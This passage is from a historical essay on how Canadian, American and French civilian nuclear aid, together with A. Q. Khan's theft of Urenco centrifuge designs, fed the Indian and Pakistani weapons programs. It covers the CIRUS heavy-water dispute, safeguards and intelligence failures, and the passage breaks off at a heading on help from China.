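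*Exporting Disaster*, a critical study of Canadian reactor sales, puts the total cost of CIRUS at about $17 million, of which Canada gave $9.5 million as aid. Canada modelled CIRUS on its own 40-megawatt NRX reactor at Chalk River, Ontario. NRX was a research reactor, but according to the study, Canada had built it to make plutonium for American weapons. Canadian engineers therefore knew how well the design suited that purpose.

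The agreement left open whether Canada or India would supply the fuel. This mattered because plutonium forms inside the fuel, and a supplier can ask for its fuel back after use. India had its own uranium ore and soon made its own fuel rods, so Canada could ask India to return little of the fuel.

The heavy water was American. Anderson's *Slow Release*, an essay on decades of research in nuclear archives, explains that Canada had already committed most of its own supply and quietly turned to the United States. In January 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission (1956), which ran the American nuclear program, approved India's request for more heavy water. The extra 11 short tons brought the total to 21, or about 19 metric tonnes. At the $28 a pound recorded in the commission's minutes, all of it would have cost India about $1.2 million. The commissioners formally determined that the additional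 sale served American national security.

They planned to require India to use the heavy water in its research reactor program and not to transfer any of it abroad. The final contract, dated 16 March 1960, went a little further, restricting the heavy water to "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes", as the State Department (1970) later quoted the clause in a telegram. But the clause did not mention explosions or the plutonium that the reactor would make with the water's help.

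CIRUS first sustained a chain reaction in 1960 and reached full power in 1963. IAEA inspectors had no right to visit it, because the agreement between Canada and India predated the agency, the two governments did not later bring the reactor under the agency's rules, and India stayed out of the NPT. Canadian inspectors did visit, but the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes the agreement's safeguards as minimal. Those safeguards left India wide scope to extract plutonium for explosives from the reactor's used fuel.

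### About one bomb's worth a year

India still had to separate the plutonium from the used fuel. To do this, it built a reprocessing plant called Phoenix next to the reactor at Trombay, near Bombay. India's Department of Atomic Energy publicly announced the plant's start-up in April 1964, in a press release included in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson, 2006), a collection of declassified documents. India also had a civilian reason to want plutonium, since it planned to use it as fuel in a later generation of power reactors.

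Published estimates of how much plutonium CIRUS could make run from about 6.6 to 10.5 kilograms a year. The sum behind them is short. A reactor of this type makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt of heat that it produces for a day. If CIRUS ran at half its capacity over a year, the result would be:

40 megawatts × 365 days × 0.5 × 0.9 grams ≈ 6.6 kilograms

At 80 percent of capacity, the same calculation gives 10.5 kilograms. The IAEA assumes that a country might be able to make a bomb from 8 kilograms of plutonium. By that standard, a reactor Canada had supplied as development aid could produce enough plutonium for about one bomb a year. The 1974 device needed perhaps one year's output, and by then the reactor had been running for fourteen years.

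How suitable plutonium is for weapons depends on how long the fuel stays in the reactor. With time, more of the plutonium-239 turns into heavier isotopes that make a bomb harder to design, so an operator who wants weapon-grade material takes the fuel out early. A power station operator normally leaves fuel in as long as possible because changing it costs money. Outsiders could therefore learn something about India's options, and perhaps its intentions, from how often it changed the fuel in CIRUS.

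### What counted as peaceful

India exploded a nuclear device at eight in the morning on 18 May 1974. Two hours later Kewal Singh, the senior official in the foreign ministry, called in David Schneider, who was running the American embassy in the ambassador's absence. Schneider (1974) reported in *Telegram 6591 From the Embassy in India to the Department of State* that Singh said India had set off an implosion device more than a hundred meters underground to keep up with the technology for mining and earth-moving. Singh also said India remained absolutely opposed to military uses of nuclear energy. Schneider replied that the United States did not believe anyone could distinguish a peaceful explosion from a military one.

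India's position was less unusual in 1974 than it sounds now. The United States had spent years studying nuclear blasts for digging canals and releasing natural gas under Project Plowshare, and the Soviet Union had a similar program. An article of the NPT also promises members the potential benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. When India accepted the words "peaceful purposes" in 1956 and 1960, it could fairly say that the leading nuclear powers thought some explosions might be peaceful.

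The same treaty also supports the American side. Members without nuclear weapons may not make any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose, and can receive the benefits of peaceful explosions only from states that already have nuclear weapons. The ban evidently covers every purpose because a device for digging a harbor would also work as a weapon. But the treaty bans such devices explicitly, which suggests that the word "peaceful" alone might not have ruled them out. India objected to the treaty as discrimination against countries without nuclear weapons and never accepted the ban.

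The United States told India only later how it interpreted the heavy-water contract. In September 1970 Pakistan, fearing an Indian test, was considering asking the United Nations to condemn peaceful nuclear explosives in countries without weapons. The State Department then told its embassy in New Delhi that developing such explosives was "tantamount" to developing weapons. It would not regard an explosion using CIRUS plutonium as peaceful under the contract, whatever India intended it for. It also asked whether Indian officials recognized this as the American view, since ten years after the contract they might well not have. The United States delivered a formal note, or aide-memoire, to India on 16 November 1970.

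Canada gave a similar warning. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau, followed by other officials, told India directly that it should not use Canadian plutonium in any kind of nuclear device, according to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011). By 1974 India knew how both suppliers interpreted their agreements, but it rejected that interpretation and insisted on its freedom to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose, including explosions.

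A supplier cannot add a clause to a signed contract by sending a letter ten years later, but the letter makes it harder for the recipient to claim an honest misunderstanding. The US Atomic Energy Commission's security staff argued along these lines in August 1974. Their *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) said that the aide-memoire had in effect warned India against exactly what it had now apparently done. It advised the government to raise the matter with India, because other countries that might build a bomb were watching, but to wait until talks about Tarapur, an American-supplied power station in India, had ended.

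On the day of the test, the American embassy in New Delhi reviewed Indian officials' past statements on nuclear policy and reported in *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974) that it found "no dissimulation" in them. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, for example, had said a year earlier that India was studying peaceful uses of nuclear explosives.

The embassy was judging only India's official statements. India had given fair notice of its legal position, but officials had said only that studies were under way. They had not said what India would do next, and they had concealed the preparations. According to Anderson, about sixty scientists and engineers worked on the test, and neither they nor the political leaders revealed the plan.

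It is unclear whether India meant the test as a step toward mining. A scientist at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, accepted India's figures for the depth and size of the blast and calculated that it had probably taken place in hard, dry rock, which a peaceful explosion might be used to excavate. This fits India's account, though a weapon test could have taken place in the same rock. American intelligence analysts had guessed at other motives in a 1972 estimate, expecting that a test would raise India's prestige, overawe its neighbors and please its voters. The declassified Indian papers discussed in The National Interest's *The Recent Declassification of India's Secret 'Long Telegram'* also show that Indian strategists had worried about China's nuclear tests since 1964.

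*Ploughshares and Swords* (Sarkar, 2022), a history of the Indian program, offers an explanation that fits both the mining talk and the strategic worries. India's nuclear leaders wanted what Sarkar calls freedom of action. They kept as many technological options open as they could and deliberately left it unclear which projects were civilian and which were military, which helped them deflect both criticism at home and foreign controls. On this account, India in 1956 accepted a reactor that could serve either purpose and avoided any commitment that would have ruled one out, but it did not set out to deceive Canada about a bomb it had already decided to build.

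India's behavior after the test partly supports that reading. In August 1974 American analysts thought India would probably start a secret program to make a few weapons. In the National Security Archive's view they were wrong, because India made no basic decision to produce weapons until the 1980s. If India had used the word "peaceful" simply as cover for an arsenal, it would probably have started building one sooner.

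The most defensible conclusion about the 1974 test alone is that India exploited a real ambiguity, knowing that both suppliers rejected its interpretation. Its later use of CIRUS is much harder to justify. The reactor ran until 2010, and by the mid-2000s it was producing a significant share of India's weapon-grade plutonium. The argument that a nuclear explosive could be a peaceful mining tool did not cover warheads. India could argue at most that its promise had lapsed when Canada ended nuclear cooperation after the test. In *Lugar India Questions*, Lugar quoted Leonard Spector, an American nonproliferation expert, to the State Department. Spector rejected the idea that the misuse was ancient history and called it "an ongoing offense".

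### Whose heavy water it was

For two years the United States tried to treat the test as a Canadian problem. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger told reporters that the material had come from "a Canadian reactor that did not have appropriate safeguards", according to Artistes pour la Paix's *Canada's plutonium mishap in India was 50 years ago this week*. He was right about the reactor but did not mention that the United States had supplied heavy water for it.

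After the test, an official of the Atomic Energy Commission also telephoned Paul Leventhal, then a young aide on a US Senate committee, to say that the United States had had nothing to do with it. By 1976 the committee had learned that the United States had supplied heavy water for the reactor, and it confronted the State Department. Leventhal (2005) recalled in *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement* that the department said the reactor had leaked 10 percent of its heavy water a year, so the American supply had run out after ten years, before India made the plutonium for the test. The committee then asked Canada, which put the loss at less than 1 percent a year.

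The two rates lead to very different amounts. If a reactor loses a fixed share of its heavy water every year, the amount left after n years is:

original amount × (1 − yearly loss)ⁿ

The table starts from 18.9 tonnes in 1960 and treats Canada's figure as exactly 1 percent.

| Yearly loss | American heavy water left in 1964 | Left in 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent, as Washington claimed | 12.4 tonnes (66 percent) | 6.6 tonnes (35 percent) |
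| 1 percent, as Canada reported | 18.2 tonnes (96 percent) | 17.1 tonnes (90 percent) |

Even at Washington's own figure for the leak rate, about a third of the American heavy water would have remained after ten years. Leventhal says that "junior-high-school arithmetic" was enough to expose the mistake, which is slightly unfair, since losing the same 1.9 tonnes of American water every year would have left none after ten. But a reactor that leaked so badly would have needed regular topping up, and the new water would have mixed with the old, so each year's leak would have carried away less American water than the one before.

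The ten-year starting point also favored Washington. India could have made the plutonium for its test at any time after 1960, and its reprocessing plant was ready in 1964. Whichever leak rate is correct, the heavy water surrounding the fuel that India removed from the reactor in those first years was mostly American.

Leventhal, a participant with strong views who was speaking almost thirty years afterward, described the American role as a secret that the government covered up. Anderson also found records showing that American diplomats had kept quiet about the heavy water because they did not want questions from Congress. Officials seem to have lost track of the evidence, which they searched for in Washington in May and June 1974 and eventually found in a cupboard in the American embassy in Delhi.

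Yet the use of American heavy water cannot have been much of a secret. The State Department had copied the contract's wording into its 1970 telegram, and the embassy mentioned the heavy water in its cable on the day of the test. By August 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission's own staff considered it "widely known", because the Canadians had said so publicly several times. The "US" in the reactor's name also referred to it. Leventhal seems to have uncovered mainly the government's reluctance to tell Congress.

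The dispute returned in 2005, when the George W. Bush administration wanted to resume nuclear trade with India, which it achieved in 2008. Senator Richard Lugar, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, said in *Senate Hearing 109-384* that India had "violated bilateral pledges" in 1974. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Joseph Cirincione of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, also concluded that India had cheated on its commitment to Canada.

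But Robert Joseph, the State Department's senior nonproliferation official, told Lugar that the government had looked into the question after the test and had not been able to reach "a conclusive answer". Electricity Forum's *United States aims to set aside India reactor controversy* reports two reasons. The government could not be sure that India had made the plutonium with American heavy water, because the reactor also held heavy water from India and a third country. The United States and India had also disagreed about what the contract covered. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project, a research group that follows nuclear exports, called Joseph's statement "flatly wrong".

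Joseph's argument about mixed water is weak, because once the operators had mixed heavy water from several countries, every batch of plutonium came from a reactor that was partly using the American supply. His point about the contract is stronger, because the clause did not define a peaceful purpose or mention plutonium. The two governments could honestly disagree about what it meant, though the administration also had an obvious interest in leaving the question open. Joseph was more clearly right when he noted, in *Questions for the Record Submitted to Under Secretary Robert Joseph* (Joseph, 2005), that India had not violated the NPT, since it had never joined.

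### Ten years of warnings

Foreign governments could tell without inspections that India was able to build a bomb. In May 1964, weeks after the reprocessing plant opened, the State Department's intelligence bureau noticed that India was changing the fuel in CIRUS every six months. The bureau thought this interval was quite short for a research reactor but ideal for making weapon-grade plutonium, the Indian newspaper The Hindu later reported. It had no direct evidence of a weapons program and thought India was unlikely to decide to build a bomb. But it thought it was "probably no accident" that everything India had done would be compatible with starting a weapons program later.

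The bureau recognized that India had already decided to have weapon-grade plutonium available without safeguards, or at least the capacity to produce it. The Canadian agreement did not prevent this. It only barred India from using either for a non-peaceful purpose.

After China tested its first bomb in October 1964, Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's nuclear program, said publicly that India could build one within eighteen months. Talk of a cheap Indian bomb puzzled Plimsoll, the Australian envoy in New Delhi. He remarked in *Savingram from Plimsoll to Department of External Affairs* that it seemed to ignore the condition that the Canadian plant be used only for peaceful purposes. In an October 1965 estimate included in Richelson's collection, American analysts noted that India might get around that condition by presenting an underground test as peaceful. India used that legal argument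 more than eight years later. By April 1966 the CIA had heard that Indian scientists were doing a little research to shorten the time it would take to produce a weapon once India decided to build one.

Canadian inspectors at Trombay in June 1968 saw data suggesting that India was moving toward a nuclear device, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022). Around September 1970, India stopped releasing statistics on its plutonium production, which Canada could use to check how much plutonium India had and where it was. This prompted Trudeau's warning.

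Rumors of an imminent test reached Washington in late 1971 and early 1972. In January 1972 the State Department's intelligence bureau estimated that India could make 20 to 30 weapons. That looks high, since nine years at full power would have given the reactor an output of roughly 60 to 95 kilograms of plutonium, enough for seven to twelve bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms per bomb. Even this smaller estimate was more than enough for a test. The bureau also warned that India might well be able to hide its preparations, because the United States was making only a modest effort to look for them.

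Canadian officials disagreed about how soon India could have a device ready. Lorne Gray, a senior nuclear official who had just been to India, believed it would take three to four years. According to the cable *India's Nuclear Intentions* (US Embassy Canada, 1972), he also saw "no chance" of a test while Gandhi and Homi Sethna, who by then led India's atomic energy commission, were in office. Other Canadian officials thought India would need no more than a year, and American diplomats in Ottawa suspected that Sethna had misled Gray. In June a Japanese diplomat, Ryohei Murata, said that India had decided to test a device in the Rajasthan desert, where it later did. The Americans discounted this because it was not the official view of Murata's ministry.

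In August 1972 the American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that India could produce a nuclear device within a few days to a year of deciding to, and that the chances it had decided were "roughly even". After India's test, the officials who reviewed this estimate complained of its "waffling judgments" and argued that its own evidence justified odds of 60 to 40 in favor. The difference seems too small to matter much, since a government willing to act on a 60 percent chance of a nuclear test should have been willing to act on a 50 percent chance.

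John Pinajian, an American scientist working in India, noticed in 1973 that his hosts were keeping him away from important people and laboratories at Trombay. The American consulate in Bombay passed on his suspicion that India might have decided to test a nuclear device. But in January 1974, four months before the test, the embassy rated an early test less likely than in previous years, partly because the Indian economy was in trouble.

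### Why nobody acted

The review after the test found "no sense of urgency" in the intelligence agencies. They had done less analysis of India during the twenty months before the explosion, and each agency assumed that another was responsible for finding hard evidence of India's intentions. Analysts also requested satellite pictures but did not ask the government's photographic experts to examine them. According to the National Security Archive, these habits reflected the priorities of President Richard Nixon and Kissinger, who were occupied with Vietnam, China and the Soviet Union and saw little value in the NPT.

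Better intelligence might not have helped, because officials doubted that they could stop India. The American embassy in New Delhi wrote in January 1972 that nothing the United States or anyone else could do at the time would influence Indian nuclear policy. Diplomats in Ottawa thought pressure would make a test more likely. Nixon had sided with Pakistan in its 1971 war with India, so relations were already bad. An American interagency study finished on 1 September 1972 recommended trying to prevent or delay a test, but warned that visible American pressure might speed it up. The study went to Kissinger, and nothing came of it. Gandhi probably approved the final preparations for a test that same month.

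The vague promise made it even harder for the suppliers to act. India had broken no rule by changing its fuel often, separating plutonium or keeping its statistics to itself, so neither supplier could accuse it of a violation before the explosion. In March 1972 Schneider, then responsible for India at the State Department, thought that the United States could answer a test with a "strong statement", but that any punishment would depend on whether the test "violated existing agreements". India and the United States disagreed about whether it would. This uncertainty over the contract weakened the American threat even before the test.

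India is a weak test of Miller's theory that outside pressure usually restrains would-be nuclear powers. American analysts listed the likely loss of foreign aid among India's reasons for caution. But as far as the declassified documents show, the United States told India how it interpreted the contract without saying what it would do if India violated it. A clearer threat might have worked. However, the estimate of August 1972 found that foreign reactions were becoming less important to India, and a threat might have strengthened the case for testing if the Indian government expected the public to resent it.

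Inspections might not have stopped India from diverting plutonium. Schneider reported on the day of the test that Canada's nuclear regulator had believed in 1972 that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or processing losses. But regular inspections would have made diversion riskier and might have shown where the plutonium was going. They would also have forced India to choose between accepting foreign controls and openly refusing them.

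### What India did for itself

Indian scientists designed the device, Indian engineers built it, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi decided to test it. India also had its own uranium and its own reasons for wanting to show what it could do. A supplier such as Canada or the United States can therefore argue, with some justification, that providing a peaceful reactor, even one good at making plutonium, does not determine a country's weapons policy.

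India may have had foreign help with the reprocessing plant. Official Indian and American documents called it indigenous, but Leventhal says his committee discovered that a secret consortium of American and European companies had supplied it. Sarkar's history makes foreign involvement plausible, since India's leaders made a policy of working with many foreign agencies and private companies at once. If Leventhal is right, India received sensitive assistance, and its program is a less clear example of an ordinary research reactor leading to a bomb. However, he names none of the companies and does not say how much of the plant they supplied.

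Foreign help was greatest where India would have taken longest to replace it. India got a proven reactor design, more than half of the money to build it, and heavy water at a time when India had no heavy-water plant. Canada also trained many Indian physicists and engineers at Chalk River. India later made its own heavy water, but the Wisconsin Project found that India's plants ran far below capacity and never produced more than 50 tonnes in a year before the mid-1980s. Fifty tonnes would still have been enough to refill CIRUS, so American heavy water mattered most in the reactor's early years.

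After CIRUS, India's next large source of plutonium free of foreign controls was a power station near Madras, which it completed in 1982. Indian engineers adapted even that station from a Canadian design. If India had had to wait for it, the test would have come at least eight years later. The delay may have been shorter, because without CIRUS, India might have built its own plutonium reactor sooner or found another seller. It had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with France in 1951, and by 1964 it was negotiating to buy a heavy-water reactor from Sweden.

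Stricter terms might have led India to buy from another supplier, but its conduct at Tarapur suggests that it would accept controls when it wanted a plant enough. The United States supplied that power station under safeguards, and understood the agreement to forbid using the station's materials, or plutonium made from them, in research on explosives. India took the plutonium for its test from CIRUS instead. This is only modest evidence that safeguards deterred India. By the time Tarapur opened in 1969, CIRUS had already been producing plutonium for years, and nobody was entitled to inspect it properly, so India had no need to test the stricter agreement.

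## Pakistan: training, an unfinished French plant and designs from a civilian company

Pakistan accepted stricter terms for its foreign reactors than India had for CIRUS, but it still built a bomb. Its first weapons used highly enriched uranium, which it made in gas centrifuges. It started from designs that A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had stolen from a Dutch contractor to Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium for power stations. The most important transfer was therefore a theft from civilian industry rather than government-approved aid.

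Governments approved other help, including training for Pakistani scientists, two reactors and a large reprocessing plant that France began but did not finish. None of this produced the material for Pakistan's first bombs, but it gave the country people who understood nuclear work. How much blame civilian assistance deserves depends on how much those people contributed to the weapons program, and on whether any supplier could have kept their skills in civilian use.

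Pakistan lost a war with India in December 1971, and with it the territory that became Bangladesh. Within two months of taking power, its new leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, gathered the country's leading scientists in Multan and told them that Pakistan would build nuclear weapons, according to *Nuclear Proliferation Today* (Spector, 1984). The project was already under way when India's 1974 test made it more urgent. The training, the research reactor and most of the work on the Canadian power station came before Bhutto's decision, while the French contract and Khan's theft came after it.

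### Training and PINSTECH

Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission began sending people abroad to train soon after the government set it up in 1956, but estimates of how many vary widely. Spector counts 37 scientists who trained in the United States alone between 1955 and 1965. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Pakistani Nuclear Program* (2018) puts the number of students sent abroad in the hundreds. Bhutto, writing in a death cell in 1978, claimed thousands, but he had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

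Foreign advisers saw training as the cautious choice. In 1960 Martin Johns, a Canadian physicist, reported to his government that the commission's few qualified staff "vegetated" without a research goal while donated equipment sat unused and went out of date. Johns thought it made no sense for Pakistan to plan a nuclear industry, and advised Canada to train graduates and give only the equipment they needed for research. *Nuclear Power Is Not Just Economics*, a history based on Pakistani, Canadian and British archives, describes this advice as influential. The advice was sensible as aid policy, but it favored training, the kind of help that safeguards control least.

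The commission's chairman, Ishrat Usmani, founded the Pakistan Institute of Nuclear Science and Technology (PINSTECH), near Rawalpindi, in 1965. The United States supplied its five-megawatt research reactor through the IAEA, which inspected it. Spector reports that the reactor was not thought to have helped the weapons program except by training technicians. The reactor's fuel supports this, because highly enriched uranium yields little plutonium. PINSTECH also had a British-designed reprocessing laboratory that could separate only insignificant amounts of plutonium. Technicians could practice reprocessing there, however, so the laboratory came closer to sensitive assistance than the reactor did.

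When American diplomats in Vienna asked about PINSTECH in November 1978, David Fischer, by then a deputy to the IAEA's director general, told them he was "troubled" because Pakistan had denied access to parts of a reactor there and one of its scientists had behaved suspiciously. A former IAEA employee thought Pakistan lacked the skill to divert much, according to declassified cables collected by the National Security Archive (2011). *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Koch and Topping, 1997) also cites a report that Pakistan used the American reactor around 1987 to test equipment for making tritium, a form of hydrogen that can increase a bomb's power. If the report is right, the reactor gave the weapons program some direct help, but only after Pakistan had learned to enrich uranium.

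Munir Khan, who was not related to A. Q. Khan, is a clearer example of how civilian training reached the weapons program. He studied at the Illinois Institute of Technology, worked at Argonne National Laboratory and ran reactor engineering at the IAEA. In 1972 Bhutto made him chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, replacing Usmani, who reportedly opposed building weapons. Much of the staff Bhutto needed already worked at the commission, so he could redirect it by changing its chairman.

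The archives suggest that Pakistan's early nuclear program was mainly the work of Usmani and the physicist Abdus Salam, who wanted electricity and modern science, and that Bhutto was an early supporter who knew little about the details. In his prison testament, however, Bhutto said he had made foreign training a priority because infrastructure was "the essential pre-requisite" for a nuclear capability, which would mean the training served a weapons plan from the beginning. The commission also decided in December 1966 to keep "secret matters" out of its minutes, and these probably included talk of weapons. Even so, the program's founders seem to have wanted mostly what they told suppliers they wanted. A supplier who correctly judged them sincere would still have been wrong about what Pakistan did next.

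### What the Karachi reactor made

Canada agreed to supply the Karachi Nuclear Power Plant (KANUPP) largely because it had already helped India and did not want to seem to favor one country over the other. The World Bank and Canada's own finance department doubted that a poor country with natural gas needed a nuclear power station. Canadian General Electric signed the contract in May 1965, and in December the Canadian government agreed to finance the whole foreign-currency cost of $48 million. Canada's foreign minister admitted to the cabinet that an Indian nuclear explosion would create "great pressures in Pakistan to produce atomic weapons", but he argued that accepting this objection would mean ruling out nuclear power in Pakistan permanently.

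The 137-megawatt reactor, which Pakistan completed in 1972, used natural uranium and heavy water, as CIRUS did. Pakistan wanted the lenient inspection terms that Canada had given India for a power station in Rajasthan, and Canada at first dropped its demand for a date by which IAEA inspections would begin. By the summer of 1969 the reactor was almost finished, but Canada could not deliver the heavy water needed to start it. The United States, which had sold India heavy water for CIRUS in return for a vague promise, could supply it but insisted on IAEA safeguards. Members of Pakistan's commission talked of stopping work in protest, but the government accepted the safeguards because it could not run the expensive plant without heavy water.

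Spector estimates that KANUPP made 24 kilograms of plutonium in a normal year, two to four times as much as CIRUS. The plutonium stayed inside the used fuel, and Pakistan had no working plant that could separate a useful amount of it. It would have been weapon-grade only if the operators had removed the fuel early. In an April 1978 study included in the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), CIA analysts considered what could happen "if the reactor should be operated" that way, which suggests they had no evidence that it was. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's statement that KANUPP "was soon producing weapons grade plutonium" is right that the reactor made plutonium, but goes further than this evidence in calling it weapons grade.

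The best evidence for a diversion comes from the early 1980s. Until then, all the fuel came from Canada, so inspectors could check that the used fuel in storage, the fresh fuel on hand and the fuel in the reactor added up to what Canada had sent. Canada stopped supplying fuel in 1976, when Pakistan refused full-scope safeguards, and in September 1980 Pakistan announced that it had finished its own fuel plant, which it would not let the IAEA inspect. The inspectors no longer knew how much fuel existed, so Pakistan could in principle have put undeclared fuel into the reactor and taken it out again without creating a discrepancy in the accounts. American officials also heard that surveillance equipment at the reactor was failing unusually often.

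In October 1981 the IAEA's director general, Sigvard Eklund, told its board that the agency could no longer certify that no diversion had occurred. The agency had never said this about a reactor before. Pakistan accepted most of the new monitoring equipment in November 1982, and the IAEA considered its safeguards adequate again in March 1983.

Spector doubts that Pakistan gained much in the interval. The reactor ran only intermittently for most of that time, the new fuel plant reportedly made very little, and inspectors were still watching some of the routes by which fuel could leave. If Pakistan diverted any plutonium at all, Spector estimates that it was enough for one or two devices at most. Koch and Topping, writing in 1997, described KANUPP as fully safeguarded and Pakistan's stock of bomb material as weapons-grade uranium. The museum's sentence is misleading because it implies that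 the reactor supplied the weapons program, when no one has shown that the program got any plutonium from it.

KANUPP's more certain contribution was its trained staff. Canada trained 32 people for the plant between 1966 and 1970 and paid for it from its aid budget, although Pakistan was originally supposed to pay. They trained others in Karachi, and by the summer of 1973 Pakistanis were running and maintaining the reactor alone. Pakistan later built a reactor at Khushab, with secret Chinese help, to make plutonium for weapons. Like KANUPP, it used natural uranium and heavy water, so engineers from Karachi would have recognized much of the technology. We can reasonably guess that some of them worked on it, but published sources don't establish whether they did.

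### Chashma and New Labs

In 1973 Bhutto began negotiating with France for a reprocessing plant at Chashma. The French company Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles (SGN) signed a detailed contract in October 1974, five months after India's test. For about $60 million, SGN would act as principal engineer, provide blueprints and some equipment, and help Pakistan buy the rest and start the plant.

The plant was far too large for its stated purpose. It could process 100 tonnes of used fuel a year, more than five times what KANUPP discharged, and produce perhaps 150 kilograms of plutonium. Spector estimates that this was enough for about thirty weapons. At the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms per bomb, it would have been enough for eighteen. Pakistan announced plans for a new power station every two years until the end of the century, which would have supplied enough fuel for the plant, but it did not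 invite bids for any until 1983. Spector concludes that French officials could hardly have misunderstood what Pakistan wanted.

France tried to control the know-how as well as the building. In 1975 it insisted on IAEA safeguards at Chashma and at any other reprocessing plant that Pakistan built with the same basic process over the next twenty years. The IAEA's board approved the agreement in February 1976, with the United States voting in favor. The clause was meant to cover locally built copies, which the older rules had missed. But to enforce it, inspectors would have had to learn that a second plant existed and establish that it used the French process.

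The United States then decided that safeguards were not enough. In August 1976 Henry Kissinger offered Pakistan a hundred attack aircraft if it gave up the plant, but Bhutto refused. In September 1977 the Carter administration cut off aid. France proposed changing the design so that the plant would produce plutonium mixed with uranium, which could not be used directly in a bomb. General Zia ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto that July, rejected the change, which convinced the French that he wanted a weapon. They stopped work under the contract in August 1978, although SGN employees kept helping with construction until late 1979. One account that the National Security Archive quotes calls what the French left behind an "empty shell". Pakistan had many of the blueprints by then, but it made little progress with them.

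Pakistan was also secretly building a smaller reprocessing plant, New Labs, next to PINSTECH. It could separate 10 to 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, which Spector equates to two to four weapons. The Belgian company Belgonucléaire and SGN, the French company working at Chashma, helped build it, though the French government may not have known about SGN's part. Koch and Topping say that construction began in 1976 and that the design was French.

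The same company worked on Chashma and New Labs at about the same time, so its engineers could have passed on the same methods at both sites. But no published document traces a particular drawing from one plant to the other, so the evidence doesn't establish that Pakistan used the Chashma blueprints to build New Labs. If New Labs did use the Chashma process, the twenty-year clause should have brought inspectors there, but Pakistan refused to admit them.

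New Labs did not supply the first bombs either. According to Dawn's *Pakistan's nuclear reprocessing will disrupt ties with US*, the CIA's deputy director told a presidential advisory board in November 1982 that Pakistan would reportedly start extracting plutonium "within the next two months or so", but the plant still appeared idle in mid-1984. By 1987 West German intelligence believed the plant had run tests with radioactive material, but Pakistan had no large source of used fuel outside safeguards until the Khushab reactor opened in 1998. French help therefore probably mattered more to the later plutonium arsenal than to the first weapons.

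Chashma fits the argument that outside pressure can stop a weapons program, because one government controlled the supply and another was willing to make sacrifices to cut it off. But the plant also drew attention away from the centrifuges. From 1974 to 1978 American intelligence agencies assumed that Pakistan would take the plutonium route, and the CIA's study of April 1978 did not cover uranium enrichment. On 2 October 1978 the United States told Pakistan that aid could resume because the French deal had fallen through. Four days later Joseph Nye, a State Department official, told Senator John Glenn that Pakistan appeared to be trying to acquire centrifuges.

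### What Khan took from the Netherlands

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the slightly heavier molecules containing U-238 drift toward the wall. The gas nearer the center contains a little more U-235, and operators feed it into the next machine. Repeating this through a few stages produces fuel for a power station, and more stages produce bomb material. Urenco, a joint British, Dutch and West German enterprise, built its plant at Almelo in the Netherlands to make fuel.

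The United States had worked with the Dutch, British and West Germans since 1960 to keep this technology secret, as Burr (2019) explains in *Maintain Impediments*. But the companies that developed the machines needed metallurgists and translators. Khan, who had trained in the Netherlands and Belgium since 1963, joined the engineering firm FDO in Amsterdam in 1972. FDO's parent company was helping to build the Almelo plant. According to Time's *PAKISTAN*, his superiors asked him to translate secret West German documents into Dutch, and he used them to compile a list of the plant's subcontractors and suppliers.

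The Dutch government investigated in 1979, and the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005) concluded that Khan had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge present at FDO and could have seen drawings of the 4-M, the newest machine. The version that parliament received in 1980 did not mention the 4-M, according to Kernenergie in Nederland. The government did not publish the full report until December 2005, although the Dutch radio program Argos (2004) had already obtained a copy.

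Accounts differ about which designs reached Pakistan. Koch and Topping name two models, the G-1 and G-2. The Dutch campaign group Stop Wapenhandel cites trade-press research that adds the 4-M, because parts of a centrifuge Pakistan later built resemble it. It is easier to establish access to a design than to show that Pakistan copied it, but nobody seriously disputes that Pakistan's program began with designs from this source.

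The British member of parliament Tam Dalyell divided what Khan had acquired into theory, metallurgical techniques and commercial knowledge of where to buy parts, and thought the last was possibly the most important (Hansard 1979). Pakistan's purchases support his view. Its officials began ordering components before Khan left the Netherlands in 1975, and Spector lists some of what they obtained.

| Company | What Pakistan bought | Purpose |
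|---|---|---|
| Vakuum Apparat Technik, Switzerland | High-vacuum valves | Controlling the flow of uranium gas |
| CORA Engineering, Switzerland | A custom-built unit that filled three transport aircraft | Turning the uranium compound into gas and back into a solid |
| Emerson Electric, Britain | More than 60 high-frequency inverters | Regulating the centrifuges' electrical supply |
| Van Doorne Transmissie, Netherlands | 6,500 hardened steel tubes | Making the centrifuges |
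| CES Kalthof, West Germany | A conversion plant, exported illegally | Making uranium hexafluoride |

Most of these sales were arguably legal, because the supplier governments' agreed list of restricted nuclear goods did not name valves, tubes or inverters with ordinary industrial uses. Van Doorne kept shipping tubes despite spoken and written warnings, according to a Dutch official quoted in a cable published by the National Security Archive. The company's manager replied that everything had happened "very openly".

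Khan's team put the machines in a plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. Koch and Topping say it began operating in 1984. They estimated that it had about 3,000 centrifuges and could make 55 to 95 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for roughly three to five bombs if each needed 20 kilograms, as they assumed. Pakistan tested its weapons in May 1998, two weeks after a new round of Indian tests.

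Pressure on Kahuta was weaker than pressure on Chashma. The United States cut off aid again in April 1979, but after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December it needed Pakistan as an ally and offered $400 million. Zia called this "peanuts" and held out for more. There was also no single supplier to persuade. The Nation's *Pakistan's Bomb* describes purchases from hundreds of companies in twenty or more countries, so a refusal by any one of them made little difference to Pakistan.

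### Help from China

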